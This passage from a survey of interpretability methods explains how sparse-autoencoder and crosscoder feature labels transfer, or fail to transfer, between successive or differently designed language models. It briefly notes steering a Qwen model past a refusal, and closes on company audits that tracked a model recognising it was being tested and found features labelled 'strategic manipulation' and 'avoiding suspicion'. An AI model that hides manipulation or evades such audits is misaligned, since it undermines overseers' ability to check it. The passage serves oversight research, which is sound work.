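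Training the SAE further on each new generation removed most of the reconstruction error, but did not always make single features as useful as before, because training can mix features without making reconstruction worse. Suppose one feature measures how formal a text is (F) and another how technical it is (T), and that the two are independent and vary equally. An adapted dictionary could replace them with (F + T)/√2 and (F − T)/√2 and reconstruct the activations equally well. A probe that read both new features could still recover F exactly, but one that read only a single new feature would predict F with an r² of 0.5, and neither old label would fit. The sparsity penalty discourages such mixing but doesn't rule it out.

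In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, probes that read only the one, two or five most useful features remained worse than in the control even after the SAE had adapted, while probes that read all the features did not. In Gemma, the smaller probes largely recovered after adaptation. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that old labels still hold. One limitation of the experiment is that its successors were worse than their predecessors. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's. A dictionary might become outdated at a different rate, or in different places, when the new model is better.

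### One dictionary for two networks

Instead of carrying the old dictionary over, researchers can train one dictionary on both networks at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method for this, the *crosscoder*. Both networks read the same text. Each feature has a single strength f, calculated from the activations of both, but a separate decoder vector for each network. Training minimises

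|a_old − â_old|² + |a_new − â_new|² + λ Σ fᵢ(|dᵢ,old| + |dᵢ,new|).

If only the new network has a feature, a decoder vector for the old one would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by the relative lengths of their two decoder vectors:

Δ = ½ [1 + (|d_new| − |d_old|) / max(|d_new|, |d_old|)].

Δ is 0.975 when the lengths are 2.0 for the new network and 0.1 for the old one, and 0.5 when the lengths are equal. In one common scheme, features with a Δ below 0.1 count as old-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those above 0.9 as new-only.

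Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Each shared feature had one decoder vector per model, and the two usually pointed in almost the same direction. This suggests that most labels for the base model's features would still apply after fine-tuning.

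Features found only in the new model need labels most, because no label from the old model describes them. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, could not readily interpret most of the features that belonged to only one model. They also found that such features tend to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated things.

### Features that only look new

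Some features that seemed to exist only in the new model turned out to be errors of the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced them to the penalty on decoder length.

The penalty can shrink a weak feature to nothing. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and should contribute an amount s to one network's activations. Training chooses the decoder length n that minimises

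(s − n)² + λn,

which is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. Let λ be 1. If the feature contributes 1 in the new network and 0.45 in the old one, the decoder lengths come out as 0.5 and 0. The crosscoder then classifies the feature as new-only, although the old network has it at nearly half the strength.

The penalty can also split one shared concept into two features. A single shared feature adds f(|d_old| + |d_new|) to the penalty. An old-only feature and a new-only feature that are active on the same words together add f|d_old| + f|d_new|, which is the same amount. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and a researcher may mistake the new-only feature for a concept that the old network lacked.

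To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues asked how well a supposedly new feature explains the old network's activations. They found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ |β f d_new − a_old|²

over many words, did the same for the new network, and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 supports the classification as new, and a ratio near 1 means that the feature is equally present in both networks. They then repeated the test separately on the reconstructed part of the old activations and on the part left over. A high ratio in the leftover part points to shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstructed part points to splitting.

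They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had classified as new-only failed these tests. The proposed remedy, BatchTopK, drops the length penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token. A split concept takes up two of these limited places instead of one, which pushes training toward merging the halves. Most of the new-only features found with BatchTopK passed the tests. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the crosscoder method to models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

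Minder and colleagues also tested whether the new-only features affect what the chat model writes. They added the new features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much the predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ reduced the difference by 50 percent, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 percent. With the original crosscoder, Δ did not predict which features had more effect.

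Many of the features made sense. One was active when a user stated something false, and another on questions about the model's own experiences. But all the features together closed only 59 percent of the gap over whole answers. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference, and that part has no labels.

### Networks of different design

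A company often replaces a model with one of a different size or design, so the two networks have no common set of activations. In principle a crosscoder can still compare them, because it needs only the same text and a separate decoder for each. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on three models of increasing size but reported only preliminary results. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use crosscoders to look for differences between models of different architectures. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained further. These models are contemporaries, but the same method would apply to successive versions.

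Because ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features, the researchers reserved 5 percent of the dictionary for features that only one model could use. On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts, this version usually found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also produced more false positives. Training fills the reserved slots no matter how similar the two models are, so a feature's presence there is weak evidence that it is exclusive.

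They therefore checked exclusivity another way, by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and using it to translate a feature. They then steered each model with its own version of the feature, and a language model rated how similar the two effects were. One feature in Qwen that passed this test controls how closely the model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Weakening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. Another, in GPT-OSS-20B, controls refusals on copyright grounds, and the researchers had not known to look for it.

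Most features in the reserved places did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and narrower features about China in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an exclusive feature does not imply an exclusive concept. Llama may well be able to describe the party's positions, and the finding is only that it has no matching direction that steers its answers in the same way.

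Features classified as shared also need checking. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The crosscoder classified 18,940 features as shared, but some of them had two decoder vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions. Separately trained networks have no reason to use the same axes, so opposite vectors need not have opposite meanings. For these pairs, the angle between decoder vectors therefore can't be used to check a label, although it was informative for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

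### Translating features from a small model to a large one

A linear map between two models can also carry a whole set of labelled features from one to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted two such maps for each pair of models,

a_large ≈ P a_small + p and a_small ≈ Q a_large + q,

by minimising the squared error. An extra term in the training kept each map close to the inverse of the other. To read the large model with the small model's SAE, they translated the large model's activations with the second map, ran the SAE, and translated the result back with the first.

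The table shows how well the large models predict text when the researchers replace the activations at one layer. Each figure is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Small and large model | Small model alone | Large model alone | Large model's activations, translated to the small model and back | Small model's activations, translated to the large model |
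|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.29 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.81 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.66 | 3.28 |

The round trip is most relevant to explaining the large model, because it measures how much of the information the later layers use can pass through the small model's space. GPT-2 medium loses very little, but Gemma 2 9B's perplexity rises from about 10.6 to 14.3, which makes it a worse predictor than the small model alone. Even a perfect round trip would show only that the information fits into the small model's space, not that the small model's features describe it.

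The translated SAEs did much worse than SAEs trained on the large model, and left up to 42 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations unexplained. One reason is that the small model has fewer dimensions, so a translated dictionary cannot represent some directions in the large model. Still, training an SAE for the larger Pythia model from translated features took 30 to 50 percent less computation than training one from scratch.

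Chen and colleagues then tested particular features. Probes trained on the smaller Pythia model worked nearly as well on the larger one, on average over eight classification tasks. Directions that make Gemma answer in another language also transferred on average. The translated direction worked about as well as one computed in the large model for some languages but hardly worked for others, and it tended to do better for more common languages.

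Chen and colleagues also compared features for sentence structure with features for meaning in the GPT-2 models. They had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They classed features that stayed active in every version as structural and the rest as semantic. They measured transfer by how closely a feature's estimated contribution to the next word in one model correlated with its contribution in the other. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models use much of their extra capacity for more specific meanings. If so, labels such as "last comma in a list" should transfer to a new model better than labels for particular subjects, which are often what safety researchers care about.

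### The same feature in a different role

A feature can match in all of these comparisons and still have a different effect in the new model. Suppose a feature in an old model is active when the user says something false and makes the model more likely to correct the user. In the new model, the feature is active on the same sentences and has the same decoder vector, but its effect on the later layers makes the model more likely to avoid an argument. Removing the feature lowers the probability of a correction from 40 to 10 percent in the old model and raises it from 15 to 35 percent in the new one.

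A crosscoder would classify this feature as shared and perfectly aligned, because its training doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations. The label "the user is wrong" still describes what activates the feature, but anyone who used it to predict that the new model will correct the user would be mistaken, because the new model can represent the feature without using it as the old one did.

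One of Chen and colleagues' transferred features did something similar. In GPT-2 small, it made one attention component put its weight on the marker at the start of the text, which in effect switches the component off. In GPT-2 medium, it did the same but also had the opposite effect, which the researchers could not explain. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose decoder vectors were unrelated or even opposed in the two models, and they suspect the fine-tuned model may be reusing old concepts in new ways. Comparing decoder vectors would miss the invented example above, in which the direction stays the same. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different circumstances.

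Li's experiment offers a way to test for a change of role. Li trained SAEs on image networks from several random starting points and paired each feature with the one in another SAE whose decoder vector was most similar. Li then removed each feature of a pair in turn and compared the effects on the network's output. If removing the first changes the output by δ and removing the second changes it by δ′, the error is

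Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²,

summed over many images, and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs.

Both features in a pair came from the same layer of the same network, so the failures had nothing to do with a new model. Two features can add the same direction to the activations but do so in different places. If c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ the cosine between the features' strengths across the images, and r the ratio of their overall strengths, the error at the layer itself is

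1 + r² − 2rcρ.

With identical directions and equal strengths (c = r = 1), this is at most 0.25 only if ρ is at least 0.875. This calculation takes less compute than the output test, and on the first set of test images it predicted whether a pair would pass that test with an error rate of at most 1.3 percent. It could be this accurate because the later layers were the same for both features. In two different models the later layers differ, so agreement at one layer would be weak evidence of agreement in the output, and researchers would have to measure the output directly.

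Nobody appears to have run this test on an old and a new language model, but the same design would work. A researcher would remove a matched feature from each model and compare how the next-word probabilities change on the same text. Li's results show that the pass rate needs a baseline, which could come from running the test on two SAEs trained on the old model. If 60 percent of pairs passed within the old model and 55 percent passed between the models, most failures would come from the SAEs. If only 20 percent passed between the models, many features would probably have changed their role.

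The half of a label that describes what activates a feature needs a separate test. Someone who has not seen the old label could write a new one from the passages that activate the feature most in the new model, and a third person could judge whether the two labels mean the same thing. Either label should also predict where the feature is active in unfamiliar text, including kinds of text that became common only after the old model's release. Li tried to test whether image features that pass the output test also keep their names, but too few features had names in the available annotations to tell.

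### Use in AI companies

Companies have begun to use these methods to assess new models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from different stages of training to follow how the model came to recognise that it was being tested. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic method for comparing stages, which takes the SAE of the model before fine-tuning and trains it further. Each feature starts as one from the original SAE, so researchers can follow how it changes.

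Anthropic experimented with SAE features and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it trained the SAE on a snapshot of the new model itself, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An SAE trained this way is much less likely to be out of date than one from an earlier model, but researchers have to label the features and check the labels for each new model.
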